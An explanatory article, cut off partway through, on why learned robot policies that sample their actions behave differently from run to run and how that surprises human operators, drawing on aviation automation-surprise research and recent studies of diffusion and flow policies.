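# Random and Multimodal Actions in Learned Robot Policies and the Surprises They Cause Operators

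## Robot policies, their operators and automation surprises

A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot observes, and often an instruction in words, into the robot's actions. Many current policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so the same scene can lead to different motions on different runs. This variation makes the robot harder to supervise for the operator, the person who watches it and can take control. Suppose a robot arm has to reach past a box to pick up a bottle. Its operator has watched ten runs, and each time the arm went round the box on the left. On the eleventh run it swings right, although neither the box nor the bottle has moved. The operator has about a second to decide whether a camera may have failed or the policy has produced a second good way of doing the job.

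Ten earlier runs that all went left are only limited evidence that a policy always goes left. If each run is an independent draw, a policy that goes right one time in ten will still produce ten lefts in a row about 35% of the time, and one that goes right one time in four will do so about 6% of the time.

### From demonstrations to motion

Roboticists usually train such a policy from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to reproduce the commands from the observations, which is called behaviour cloning. In its probabilistic form, training adjusts the network to raise the probability it assigns to each demonstrated action, given the accompanying observation. If the arm tends to pass boxes on the left, that tendency comes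 from the demonstrations and from how the network fitted them, not from a rule that someone wrote.

A known weakness of the method is that an early error can carry the robot into a state that the demonstrator rarely visited. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that another error becomes more likely there. Some odd-looking motions are the start of a failure, so the operator has good reason to be nervous about unfamiliar motion.

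Once trained, the policy runs in a loop. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of this loop that is now common. The policy takes in the latest few observations and predicts a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, all at once. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, then the policy takes in new observations and predicts a new chunk to replace the rest of the old one. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the policy plans again. In an example from *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), the chunk has five actions and the robot executes three. Large models work with longer chunks. In the tests in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), a model called π0.5 predicted 50 actions at a time and the robot executed the first ten.

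A very short execution horizon can make the robot jitter, because successive actions may belong to different plans, but a long one makes it react late, because it is acting on old images. Chi and colleagues found eight actions best on most of the tasks they tried. Eight actions last 0.4 seconds on a robot that takes 20 commands a second and 0.8 seconds on one that takes ten, so the policy in the opening scene may well plan again before the operator has decided anything. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ODE Policy* that the most common kinds of sampled policy generate each chunk independently of where the last one ended.

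### What the operator has to predict

Engineers have divided work between people and robots for decades, and *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the terms for these arrangements. In supervisory control, as William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan first proposed it, a person gives high-level commands and an automatic routine handles the details. In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. A robot that runs on its policy until the operator steps in combines supervisory and traded control. The takeover is the moment when the operator replaces the policy as the source of the robot's commands.

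To take over from a robot, the operator has to notice something, judge it, reach for the controls and give a command, and the robot keeps moving during all of these steps. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels that far if the operator hesitates for one second. Waiting until the arm is visibly about to hit something is therefore too late, so the operator has to act earlier, on a guess about where the arm is going to be.

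An operator who wrongly guesses that the arm will recover may let a real fault continue until there is a collision. An operator who mistakes a sound right-hand pass for a fault interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and may make matters worse by dragging the arm across the box, back towards the familiar left.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline pilots faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when computers took over much of the flying and pilots became supervisors. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how crews worked with the new systems, named the resulting events automation surprises. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) define an automation surprise as a situation in which the automatic flight system surprises the crew by something it does or fails to do. The same definition applies to robots.

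Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reprinted a case from a survey of Boeing 737-300 pilots. A crew had entered a planned cruising altitude of about 31,000 feet into the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet, and they did, but they never changed the entry. Later the aircraft flew past the point where the display showed that the descent should begin, even though the autopilot and the vertical navigation function were both on. By the time the crew had worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. When they started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The steep descent set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to the aircraft's limit.

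Other pilots had similar surprises. Nine pilots in the survey reported that the system had failed to begin a descent on time, and there were 28 reports of the system changing its own settings without a command. These counts rely on the memories of 135 volunteers, out of 887 pilots who received the questionnaire, so they are better evidence of what kinds of surprise occur than of how often they occur. A simulator study by Sarter and Woods gives firmer numbers. Of the twenty airline pilots they had abort a takeoff, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and only four handled the automation entirely correctly.

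Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom caught such misunderstandings from their instruments. Crews usually noticed when the aircraft did something unexpected, which could leave too little time to recover. The risk of these surprises was greatest when three conditions were present together: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A robot running on a learned policy easily meets the first and third conditions, and its operator, like a flight crew, often learns of a change of plan by watching the arm move.

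The comparison fails on the second condition. The flight management system followed fixed rules, so a pilot who knew them and remembered the old altitude entry could have predicted that the aircraft would not descend. Better training and clearer displays of the system's settings are therefore sensible remedies in a cockpit, and Sarter and Woods recommended both. A robot's operator with an equally complete understanding would know every demonstration, how the policy samples its actions, and that it goes left nine times in ten. The operator's best prediction for the next run would still be "left", and it would be wrong one time in ten. Understanding does help in another way, since an operator who knows that the arm sometimes goes right has less reason to mistake a right-hand pass for a fault.

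### Control modes, action modes and scatter

Much of the aviation literature is about "modes", a word that has two meanings here. The modes that confused pilots were control modes, which are states of the system that determine who or what is in command, and of what. On a robot, "autonomous" and "teleoperated" are control modes. An action mode is one of several distinct ways of acting in the same situation, such as passing the box on the left. A policy whose distribution contains several separate action modes is a multimodal policy (elsewhere in AI, "multimodal" usually refers to several kinds of input, such as images and text). In the opening scene the control mode never changes, so a panel reading "autonomous" would be correct on all eleven runs but would not warn the operator about the swing to the right.

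Other variation between runs is ordinary scatter around one motion. Suppose the arm passes 20 centimetres to the left of the centre of the box on average, and strays from that line by about two centimetres from one run to the next. An operator who expects it to pass on the left with some room to spare will be right every time. If instead half the runs pass 20 centimetres to the left and half 20 centimetres to the right, with the same small scatter around each path, the runs fall into two separate groups. The operator needs to know that there are two paths, but someone who recorded only the overall spread would miss this. They would get a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres, which could equally come from a single, very sloppy motion.

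Action modes can differ in order and timing as well as direction. Chi and colleagues distinguish different ways of reaching the same immediate goal from different orders of doing things, as when a robot has to push two blocks into place and can start with either. In *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026) describe modes that differ in timing, such as when a robot that has to grab an object moving back and forth can reach for it on this pass or wait for the next. An operator could find the wait as surprising as a swing to the wrong side.

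The boundary is also not always visible from moment to moment. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, note that similar states can lead to different routes even though the actions at that instant overlap. Two runs that end up on opposite sides of an obstacle may begin almost identically, in which case the operator can't tell from the first part of the motion which side the robot will take.

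Jia and colleagues state that clearly distinct actions for the same observation occur in only a small part of robot tasks. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the demonstrated actions for a given observation differ only slightly. If that holds more widely, much of the variation an operator sees will be small differences around one action, with an occasional choice between distinct actions.

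### Why not simply average?

It would be easy to build a policy with no randomness at all. The network could output a single action for each observation, and training could penalise the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one. The trouble is what this penalty rewards. For any single prediction c, the expected squared error is

E[(a − c)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] − c)²

where a is the demonstrated action, E[a] is its average for that observation and Var(a) is its variance. No choice of c affects the first term. The second vanishes when c equals the average, so the best prediction under this penalty is the average of the demonstrations.

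The average is a good prediction when the demonstrations scatter around a single motion, but it can be a terrible one when they split between two. In the earlier example, the two groups of runs pass 20 centimetres to either side of the centre of the box, so their average runs straight into the middle of it. Aiming there gives an expected squared error of 404 square centimetres. Aiming for the collision-free left-hand path gives 804, because half the demonstrations then lie 40 centimetres away. Minimising squared error therefore leads the policy into the box. An uneven split does not necessarily help. If 60% of the demonstrations go left, the average moves only four centimetres to the left, which still hits a box 20 centimetres wide. Penalising the absolute error replaces the average with the median, but Gao and colleagues warn that taking the median of each coordinate separately can also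 produce an invalid motion.

In an experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a real robot had to push an object to a target with an obstacle in the way. The researchers collected 100 demonstrations, half going left and half right. A policy trained on squared error pushed straight ahead and failed all 20 trials. A method that scores possible next states, and therefore picks a side, succeeded in 95% of trials.

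Deterministic models do not always fail by averaging, though. Fujita and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach round an obstacle from 48 demonstrations, again split evenly between the sides, and ran each model 200 times. Their deterministic model failed through averaging in only 7% of trials. Part of the reason may be that the model keeps a memory of the run so far. Once the arm has drifted slightly left, the current situation most resembles the demonstrations that went left, so a small early drift can determine which side the arm takes. *Residual Modeling* found a related result when it averaged 16 sampled chunks at every planning step. Average success did not fall in any of three evaluations, though individual tasks got better or worse. This would be expected if most of the samples differed only by scatter.

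When a robot can do a task in distinct ways, its policy has to keep the alternatives separate. Fujita and colleagues did this with models that output several candidate motions and a weight for each, and failures caused by averaging fell to between 0 and 2.5%. Diffusion and flow policies, which are now more common, turn a random starting vector into an action chunk, and a different vector can send the robot to a different side. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) applied a diffusion policy to driving. Its basic version could represent conflicting left and right decisions but could be inconsistent in complicated city traffic. Sampling can keep the arm from hitting the box, but the operator cannot know in advance which side the arm will take.

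## How one scene can produce different actions

When the arm in the opening example swings right on its eleventh run, it is using the same neural network that sent it left ten times. A trained network is a fixed function, so what differs from run to run is its input. In a sampled policy the input includes random numbers as well as camera images and joint positions. *Retriever* (2026) describes a sampled policy as a deterministic function with an extra random input:

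a = f(o, z)

where o is the observation, z stands for the random numbers and a is the resulting action chunk. Anyone who stored both o and z could reproduce a. Computers usually generate z from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole random sequence, so storing the seed would also do. Policies differ in when they draw z and how they use it, and one popular type draws nothing at all when it runs on the robot.

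### Flow policies

A flow policy starts with a random action chunk and gradually turns it into a sensible one. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out the usual recipe. Training takes a demonstrated chunk a and a random vector z of the same size, and mixes them:

x = t·a + (1 − t)·z

At t = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, z, and at t = 1 it is the demonstration, a. The network b receives only x, t and the observation o, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. Many different pairs of a and z produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average of their directions.

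To act, the policy draws the initial noise z from N(0, I), which means that each entry is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1. It then solves

da/dt = b(a, t | o), starting from a(0) = z

and the robot receives the result, a(1). Only the draw of z is random. Everything after it is ordinary calculation, so the action is a deterministic function of z and o. In practice the computer solves the equation in a few steps. Pan and colleagues mostly used nine, and Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used ten for the π0.5 model. That model's chunk holds 50 actions, each padded to 32 numbers, so its initial noise consists of 1,600 random numbers.

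A single random number is enough to show how noise becomes a choice. Let the action be just the side on which the arm passes the box, with −1 for 20 centimetres to the left of its centre and +1 for 20 centimetres to the right, and let half the demonstrations go each way. The average direction then has an exact formula:

b(a, t) = [tanh(t·a / (1 − t)²) − a] / (1 − t)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Here it gives the average destination of the demonstrations that could have produced the current value of a. It is close to 0 early on, because the mixture is nearly all noise and both sides remain possible, and later it is close to −1 or +1.

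From z = 0.2, four equal steps take the value to 0.15, 0.12, 0.18 and finally 0.97, almost the full 20 centimetres to the right. Starting from −0.2 gives the mirror image and sends the arm left. A start at exactly 0 stays at 0, and paths from different starts never cross. An exact solution therefore sends every negative z to the left and every positive z to the right.

In this example, the last step almost entirely determines where a draw ends, and coarse steps can give wrong results close to the boundary. With four steps, about 4% of draws end less than 10 centimetres from the centre, which is inside a box 20 centimetres wide. With nine steps, about one in 4,000 do. A real network only approximates b, so its error rate will differ, but the arm can occasionally head for the middle even when the policy has learned both sides.

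When nine in ten demonstrations go left, the boundary moves from 0 to 1.28, because a standard normal draw exceeds 1.28 one time in ten. The eleventh run in the opening example would then be one where z was above 1.28.

### A boundary that moves with the image

The boundary also depends on the camera image. For instance, demonstrators may have gone right more often when the box stood slightly further to the left, and the policy will have learned that tendency. If the policy goes right with a probability of 50% for one image, the boundary is at 0. In a second image, a faint shadow makes the box appear a few millimetres further left, so the probability rises to 52% and the boundary moves to −0.05. If z is −0.03 both times, the arm goes left with the first image and right with the second. The paths are 40 centimetres apart, although the noise is identical and an operator would probably see no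 difference in the scene.

In one dimension, a random z falls between the old boundary and the new one with a probability of 2%, which is exactly the change in the probability of going right. Only these draws, which lie close to the boundary, lead to a different action. Some engineers use the same z on every run, which removes the random draw but leaves the action sensitive to the image. Fixing z could make matters worse for a particular scene if the chosen value lies near that scene's boundary.

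With 1,600 random numbers, the boundary is a surface in 1,600-dimensional space, and no single number determines whether the robot goes left or right. A policy that lost one of the two action modes in training has no such boundary.

### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy also starts from noise and removes it step by step, but the original sampling method adds some new noise along the way. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, write one step as

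a(τ−1) = (1/√α) · [a(τ) − ((1 − α)/√(1 − ᾱ)) · ε(o, a(τ), τ)] + σ·z(τ)

where τ counts down to zero, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the current chunk, and α, ᾱ and σ are numbers from a preset schedule. The bracket removes some of the estimated noise. The last term adds a fresh random vector z(τ), scaled by σ.

Chi and colleagues explain that this method has two sources of variation. The initial noise helps determine which action mode the chunk moves towards, and the noise added later can push it into another mode. In the one-dimensional example, a start at 0.2 would no longer guarantee a pass on the right, because a negative draw in an early step could carry the value below zero. A negative draw near the end would rarely do so, because the added noise is small by then.

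To generate actions faster on their real robots, Chi and colleagues used denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM). DDIM usually sets σ to zero, so the only random input is the initial noise, and the policy becomes a deterministic function of z and o, like a flow policy. They trained the network with 100 denoising steps, but with DDIM it needed only ten on the robot and produced a chunk in 0.1 seconds.

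Two robots with identical diffusion networks can therefore vary in different ways, depending on the sampling method. To replay a surprising motion from a robot that uses DDIM, an engineer needs one stored random vector for each action chunk. If the robot uses the original method, the engineer needs the vectors from every denoising step, or the seed that generated them.

### Policies that choose tokens

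A transformer can generate actions much as a language model generates text, by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network gives every token i a score s(i), and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is the temperature. Take two tokens, "left" and "right", with the score for "left" higher by 2.2. At a temperature of 1 the odds are about nine to one, so the policy picks "left" 90% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds and raises this to 99%, while doubling it gives 75%. Temperature zero means the greedy choice, in which the policy always takes the token with the highest score and draws nothing at random. The greedy choice still has a boundary, though. When two scores almost tie, a tiny change in the image can reverse their order.

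A chunk needs many tokens, and drawing each one independently can combine parts of different plans. Pearce and colleagues showed this with a simulated claw machine, in which a policy had to pick a point on a toy by choosing two coordinates. When the policy drew the coordinates separately, some points missed every toy because their coordinates suited different toys. A robot arm might similarly combine the sideways motion of a left-hand pass with the wrist angle of a right-hand one. Policies that generate tokens in sequence can avoid this by making each draw depend on the tokens before it.

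The first few draws can then matter far more than the rest. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, studied π0-FAST, a model whose first tokens describe the broad sweep of a motion and whose later tokens add detail. They put four blocks around a bowl, told the robot to pick up "the block" and replaced the first tokens of its chunk with tokens for a movement towards one particular block. Replacing one token sent the arm to the intended block in 38% of trials, and replacing two did so in every trial. When they instead replaced two later tokens, the arm still put a block in the bowl, but less often the intended one.

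The chunks in this experiment had between 8 and 36 tokens, so a small part of the sequence can determine where the arm goes. However, Chan and Kao inserted tokens for a fast movement in one direction. Their result shows how strongly the early tokens affect the arm's movement, but not how much those tokens vary when the policy chooses them itself.

### ACT and the latent set to zero

ACT (action chunking with transformers) belongs to a family of policies that summarise the differences between demonstrations in a latent variable. During training, an encoder network compresses each demonstrated chunk of actions into a short vector, the latent, and a decoder network learns to reconstruct the chunk from the observation and the latent. The latent can supply information that the observation lacks, such as which side the demonstrator chose or how fast they moved. A training penalty keeps the latents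 close to a standard normal distribution.

When the policy runs on the robot, it has no demonstrated chunk to encode. It could draw a latent from the normal distribution, and different draws could produce different motions. Standard ACT instead sets the latent to zero, the mean of that distribution, so the same observation produces the same chunk, apart from rounding errors.

How well this works depends on where zero falls in the latent space. If the latent encodes the side and nine in ten demonstrations go left, zero is well inside the region that leads left, and the arm will keep going left. If the demonstrations split evenly, zero may lie on the boundary between the sides. The decoder is a continuous function, so it could then produce a motion in between, straight at the box. Many tasks don't involve such a choice. In Cowling's tests, ACT models trained on 100 demonstrations picked up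 a green ball and put it in a basket in 37 of 40 attempts.

### Images and timing

With sampling switched off, the action depends only on the observation, but a real robot never gets quite the same observation twice. Its camera adds noise, the daylight changes, and the person who resets the scene puts the bottle down a millimetre from where it was. *CLIFT* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for particular tasks, warns that small differences in placement, lighting and hardware wear can considerably change how hard a task is. Most of these differences alter a motion only slightly, but near a decision boundary they can change which motion the robot makes.

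Timing adds to the variation. The latest image from a camera that takes 30 images a second can be up to 33 milliseconds old, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second covers about eight millimetres in that time. The policy then needs time to compute. In Cowling's tests, the control loop waited for each new chunk of actions. Other robots keep moving while they compute, and Gao and colleagues point out that a target can then be out of date before the robot acts on it. The size of the error depends on how long that computation took. *VLALagBench* (2026) found the effect of such delays regular enough for a model to predict task success on a given computing system.

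It is harder to say how sensitive current policies are to small changes in the image. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the winning policy from a contest in simulated household tasks, using the official trained network and seeds. On three of the 50 tasks, their score differed from the published one by more than 27%. They suspect the simulator draws lighting, shadows or objects slightly differently each time. But they did not isolate the cause, and with only ten trials per task, a few more or fewer successes could produce a large gap.

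*rMuscle* (2026) reports much less variation. In simulation, a two-armed robot lifted two bottles, then did so again with different lighting and starting positions. Its hands followed almost the same paths both times, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 for each arm, where 1 would mean that the paths pointed in exactly the same direction. This is a single illustrative comparison, and little variation would be expected because the task offers no obvious choice between different ways of doing it.

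### Rounding errors

Even identical images can produce different outputs, because computers round their results. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs it may change the order of the additions depending on the size of the job.

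*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a language model given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for those after it, so one difference can lead to more. The actions of a robot policy that generates action tokens in sequence can diverge in the same way.

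Thinking Machines Lab traced the problem to the way servers combine requests from several users into one batch. The batch size changes with the number of users, and the order of the additions changes with the batch size. Many engineers had previously blamed the processor's parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order. When the lab used software that kept the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

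The type of processor can also change a model's output. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that greedy outputs differed between at least two types of GPU on 31% to 100% of test problems, depending on the set-up. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) found a smaller effect in a system that assigns robot images to codes in a learned action vocabulary. Switching from one type of GPU to another changed 2.5% to 8% of 10,240 assignments.

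If a robot sends its images to a shared server, the batch problem could make its behaviour depend on how many other robots the server is handling. The problem should be mostly absent when a robot carries its own computer and processes one observation at a time.

### How feedback amplifies small errors

A rounding error usually changes an action by far less than an operator could see. But each action affects the next image, which affects the next action, and this feedback can make the difference grow until it matters. If every step increased the difference by 20%, it would be about 9,000 times larger after 50 steps.

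Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested whether a change of hardware alone can alter how robot policies behave in simulation. They kept the trained network, seed and starting state the same and changed only the CPU or GPU. Repeat runs on the same machine were identical to the last bit. Changing the hardware made runs diverge in seven of eight comparisons, and sometimes turned a success into a failure or the reverse.

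In one simulated run, the robot had to handle a bowl. Repeating it on a different main processor produced a tiny discrepancy in the simulated physics at the first step. The camera images remained identical until step 54, and the robot's actions until step 58. By step 88, the simulator counted the task as finished in one run but not the other. Much of the discrepancy's growth came from contact between the bowl and the table while the gripper was lifting the bowl. Errors can easily grow during contact, since a gripper that closes a fraction of a millimetre higher may slip off a rim it would otherwise have caught.

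Feedback can also shrink errors, as when a policy that keeps steering towards a ball corrects a small early deviation. When Jiang and colleagues ran ten LIBERO tasks on a different main processor, the simulated physics diverged in all ten, but the images and actions differed in only five. In a similar comparison on CALVIN, another set of simulated tasks, none of 50 pairs of runs diverged.

On a real robot, camera noise and imperfect resets introduce much larger differences than rounding errors do, and these differences pass through the same feedback loop. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a real arm behaves differently on two runs, unless the arm is already very close to a boundary.

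### Repeated runs

In simulation, researchers can repeat a scene and change only the random draw. *TapSampling* (2026) did this with a policy that samples its actions, using chains of five tasks. The policy completed an average of 4.39 tasks per chain. Allowing one retry after a failure turned 39.5% of the failed tasks into successes and raised the average to 4.61. Many of the failures therefore came from bad random draws, since the policy was able to do the task.

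Tests on physical machines are harder to interpret. In an early example, *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested three cars of the same model and found significant variation, both between the cars and between runs of the same car. The cars varied in how they monitored and alerted their drivers and in how safely they drove. In some cases they did best in a construction zone, one of the hardest settings. Software can vary like this without drawing its actions at random. A system that computes a single answer for each image can vary just as much if changes in the light affect how it interprets the road.

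Those results are six years old, and newer tests of Tesla's system have mostly measured how well it copes with different situations, which can't show how often it would do the same thing in the same situation. Teague reports in *Tesla FSD Works Well Most of the Time* that the firm AMCI Testing drove a 2024 Model 3 for more than 1,000 miles and that the system worked almost flawlessly in most situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), a Tesla passed all ten test cases on a closed track, which involved another car turning left and a dummy of a child crossing the road.

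Cowling's study comes closer to what an operator needs to know. It used a small, cheap arm and ten fixed arrangements of the balls. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, the number of successes out of ten differed by two on average. The results for individual arrangements varied more than those totals suggest. Of 100 second attempts at the same arrangement, 40 ended differently from the first. The second attempt succeeded in 39 of 56 cases after a success and in 23 of 44 after a failure, so one success was only a modest reason to expect another. Part of the gap between those two success rates may also reflect that some of the trained policies were better than others.

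We can't tell from these figures how much of the variation came from sampling, because Cowling put the balls back by hand in 20-second breaks and the light in the room varied. In the main comparison, only Diffusion Policy and π0.5 had repeat tests, and both draw random noise. Each ACT model ran through the ten arrangements only once. Repeating the ACT tests would have helped separate the causes, because any variation between runs would have come from something other than sampling.

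Switching robots can change the outcome more than repeating a run on the same one. *SPACE* (2026) trained a policy on the control commands recorded from one robot arm and then moved it to a second arm of the same model. The policy's success rate fell from 98% to 18%. The researchers point to differences in wear, manufacturing and details such as cable tension. An operator who has learned what to expect from one arm may therefore be wrong about another of the same model.

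Some laboratories control the starting conditions more tightly. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots, with displays to help staff restore the starting arrangement, though some placement errors were still expected. *CLIFT* ran 100 trials per task over five to ten fixed arrangements, so each arrangement was tried 10 to 20 times. It reports the average success rate for each task, which is the right figure for comparing policies but not for judging how predictable they are. A policy would score 50% if it always succeeded from half of the arrangements and always failed from the rest, or if it succeeded half the time from every arrangement. An operator could learn when to step in with the first kind of policy, but with the second, every run would have an even chance of failing.

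## How many action modes trained policies actually show

A policy that starts from random noise can go left on one run and right on the next, but once trained it may always go the same way. Recent measurements suggest that many diffusion and flow policies vary much less in the same situation than researchers expected in 2023, when Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy.

The Diffusion Policy paper illustrated the expectation of multimodal actions with Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In one situation, the robot had to reach the bottom of the block to push it, and could go round either side. Diffusion Policy went left on some runs and right on others, but kept to one side within each run. Two older methods were biased towards one side, and another failed to commit to either.

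The plot was good evidence that a diffusion policy can keep two action modes, but weak evidence of how often policies do, because it showed paths from only one block position and used the best-performing saved version of the network.

### Single clusters in symmetrical situations

Pan and colleagues compared flow policies with regression policies, which output a single action for each observation, on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The flow policies did more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. If they did better because they keep alternative actions separate, the gap should have been largest on tasks that offer a choice. But there was no substantial gap on Push-T, which offers such a choice. The gaps appeared on tasks that require precision, such as Tool-Hang, which involves an exact insertion.

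They then looked for the alternatives directly by freezing three ambiguous situations and sampling many action chunks from different initial noise. In Push-T, they put the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where left and right are equally good. In Kitchen, a simulated arm was about to start a series of jobs it could do in several orders. In Tool-Hang, the arm was about to make the insertion, where the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The samples formed a single cluster in all three cases, and in Push-T every path went to the same side.

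Pan and colleagues also compared three ways of using the noise: drawing it fresh at random, always setting it to zero, and having the robot carry out the average of 64 sampled actions. In that order, the policy scored 0.97, 0.97 and 0.95 on Push-T; 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 on Kitchen; and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 on Tool-Hang. If the samples had been split between left and right, averaging them should have lowered the scores sharply.

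This test can still miss a brief choice, because a success rate covers the whole run and the robot replans every few actions. An averaged action might carry the robot straight ahead for a fraction of a second before it drifts off centre and the policy picks a side. On Tool-Hang, the ambiguity is in how long to pause, and the average of waiting and moving is moving slowly, which may do no harm. The sampled clusters are more direct evidence, but they cover only three situations.

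Some conflict between demonstrations may also remain hidden in the data. To remove it, Pan and colleagues built a new training set by running a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so that the same observation always came with the same action. With this data, the success rate fell from 0.78 to 0.72 for flow policies and rose from 0.58 to 0.64 for regression policies, which cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 8. Conflicting demonstrations could account for part of the original gap, but the new data came from a policy instead of people and may have differed in other ways.

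### Variation that comes from the scene

Demonstrations can contain different ways of doing a task while the policy shows only one at a time. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the observation. Even a very coarse grid over a space of d dimensions needs 2^d points. For an observation of 20 numbers that is about a million, and the usual Push-T dataset has only 206 demonstrations. Two demonstrators will therefore rarely make opposite choices in nearly the same situation. If one goes left and the other goes right when the block is two centimetres away from where it was for the first, the network can learn a rule that switches sides somewhere between the two positions.

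A policy of this kind still varies between runs, but the variation comes from the scene. Pan and colleagues ran several policies 1,000 times each in Kitchen and recorded the order in which the arm completed its tasks. A flow policy with random noise, the same policy with zero noise, and a regression policy all produced a similar mix of orders. The last two use no random sampling, so their variation must have come from differences in the observations.

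An operator might find this kind of variation as hard to predict as a random draw. When Pan and colleagues nudged the robot and measured how much the next action changed, the regression policy reacted more strongly than the flow policy in every comparison they reported, and twice as strongly on the version of Push-T that uses positions instead of images.

### Ten trainings, two directions

In Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, policies may have shown one action mode because the data rarely presented two for the same observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, removed this explanation. They started the Push-T block 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. During training they paired half of every batch with its mirror image in the other half, which gave the two directions exactly equal weight at each step.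 They trained ten diffusion policies in this way, changing only the seed for the random choices made during training. (The noise that a finished policy draws while it runs is a separate source of randomness.)

Each of the ten policies ran 50 times. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its favoured direction. Eight policies never used the other direction, and the remaining two used it in 12 of their combined 100 runs. The favoured direction differed from one training seed to another. Nothing in the task or the data favoured either direction, so the preference must have arisen by chance during training.

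The policies' actions were far from the even split in their training data, a loss of demonstrated alternatives called mode collapse. However, fifty identical runs do not prove that an action mode has disappeared.

The result is compatible with the 2023 findings. Two of the ten policies went both ways, and Zhang and colleagues found that policies concentrated on fewer action modes as training went on, so a network saved at a favourable point in training could still go both ways.

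### How training loses an action mode

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the diffusion method itself caused the problem. They built a reference denoiser directly from the demonstrated chunks, using a formula instead of a trained network, and ran it with the same number of sampling steps. It produced both directions about equally often. From 256 noise vectors, it generated actions close to 174 different demonstrations, while the trained networks, given the same vectors, came close to only 2.6 on average. The networks turned nearly all of the noise into the same few actions, so the problem came from what they had learned.

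Their explanation starts with training, which pairs noise and actions at random, so a clockwise chunk is as likely as an anticlockwise one to get a particular noise vector. Robot actions consist of relatively few numbers, and the chunks for the two directions can lie close together, so the two groups overlap heavily once training adds noise. For a noisy input in the overlap, the prediction with the smallest squared error is near the average of the two directions.

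That average is correct at high noise levels, and the reference denoiser predicts it too. But as the noise falls, the prediction has to change quickly from the shared average to one direction or the other. If a network learns this change too weakly, the samples bunch near the middle, where a small bias is enough to send them all the same way. Suppose that halfway through denoising, the samples should be spread between −0.5 and 0.5, with negative values going left and positive values going right. If the network has squeezed them between −0.02 and 0.02, an error of 0.05 to the right puts all of them on the right. The random order of the training examples can easily leave such a bias, and feedback between the robot and the scene can then strengthen it.

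To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input from one direction's centre towards the other's and measured how much the predicted action changed. At the noise level where the two directions should begin to separate, the reference denoiser's prediction changed by 4.29 units. The trained networks' prediction changed by 0.24, or 5.6% as much.

### Matching noise to actions

Their remedy changes only how noise is paired with actions during training, and the finished policy draws its noise exactly as before. For each training batch, the computer draws as many noise vectors as there are action chunks, then pairs them to make the total distance between chunks and vectors as small as possible. Suppose a batch has two actions, −1 for left and +1 for right, and two noise draws, −0.7 and 0.4. The computer pairs −1 with −0.7 and +1 with 0.4 because the total distance is 0.9, compared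 with 3.1 for the opposite pairing. Over many batches, leftward actions tend to be paired with one region of the noise and rightward actions with another. The network therefore no longer has to separate them from a shared average, and nobody has to label the direction of each demonstration.

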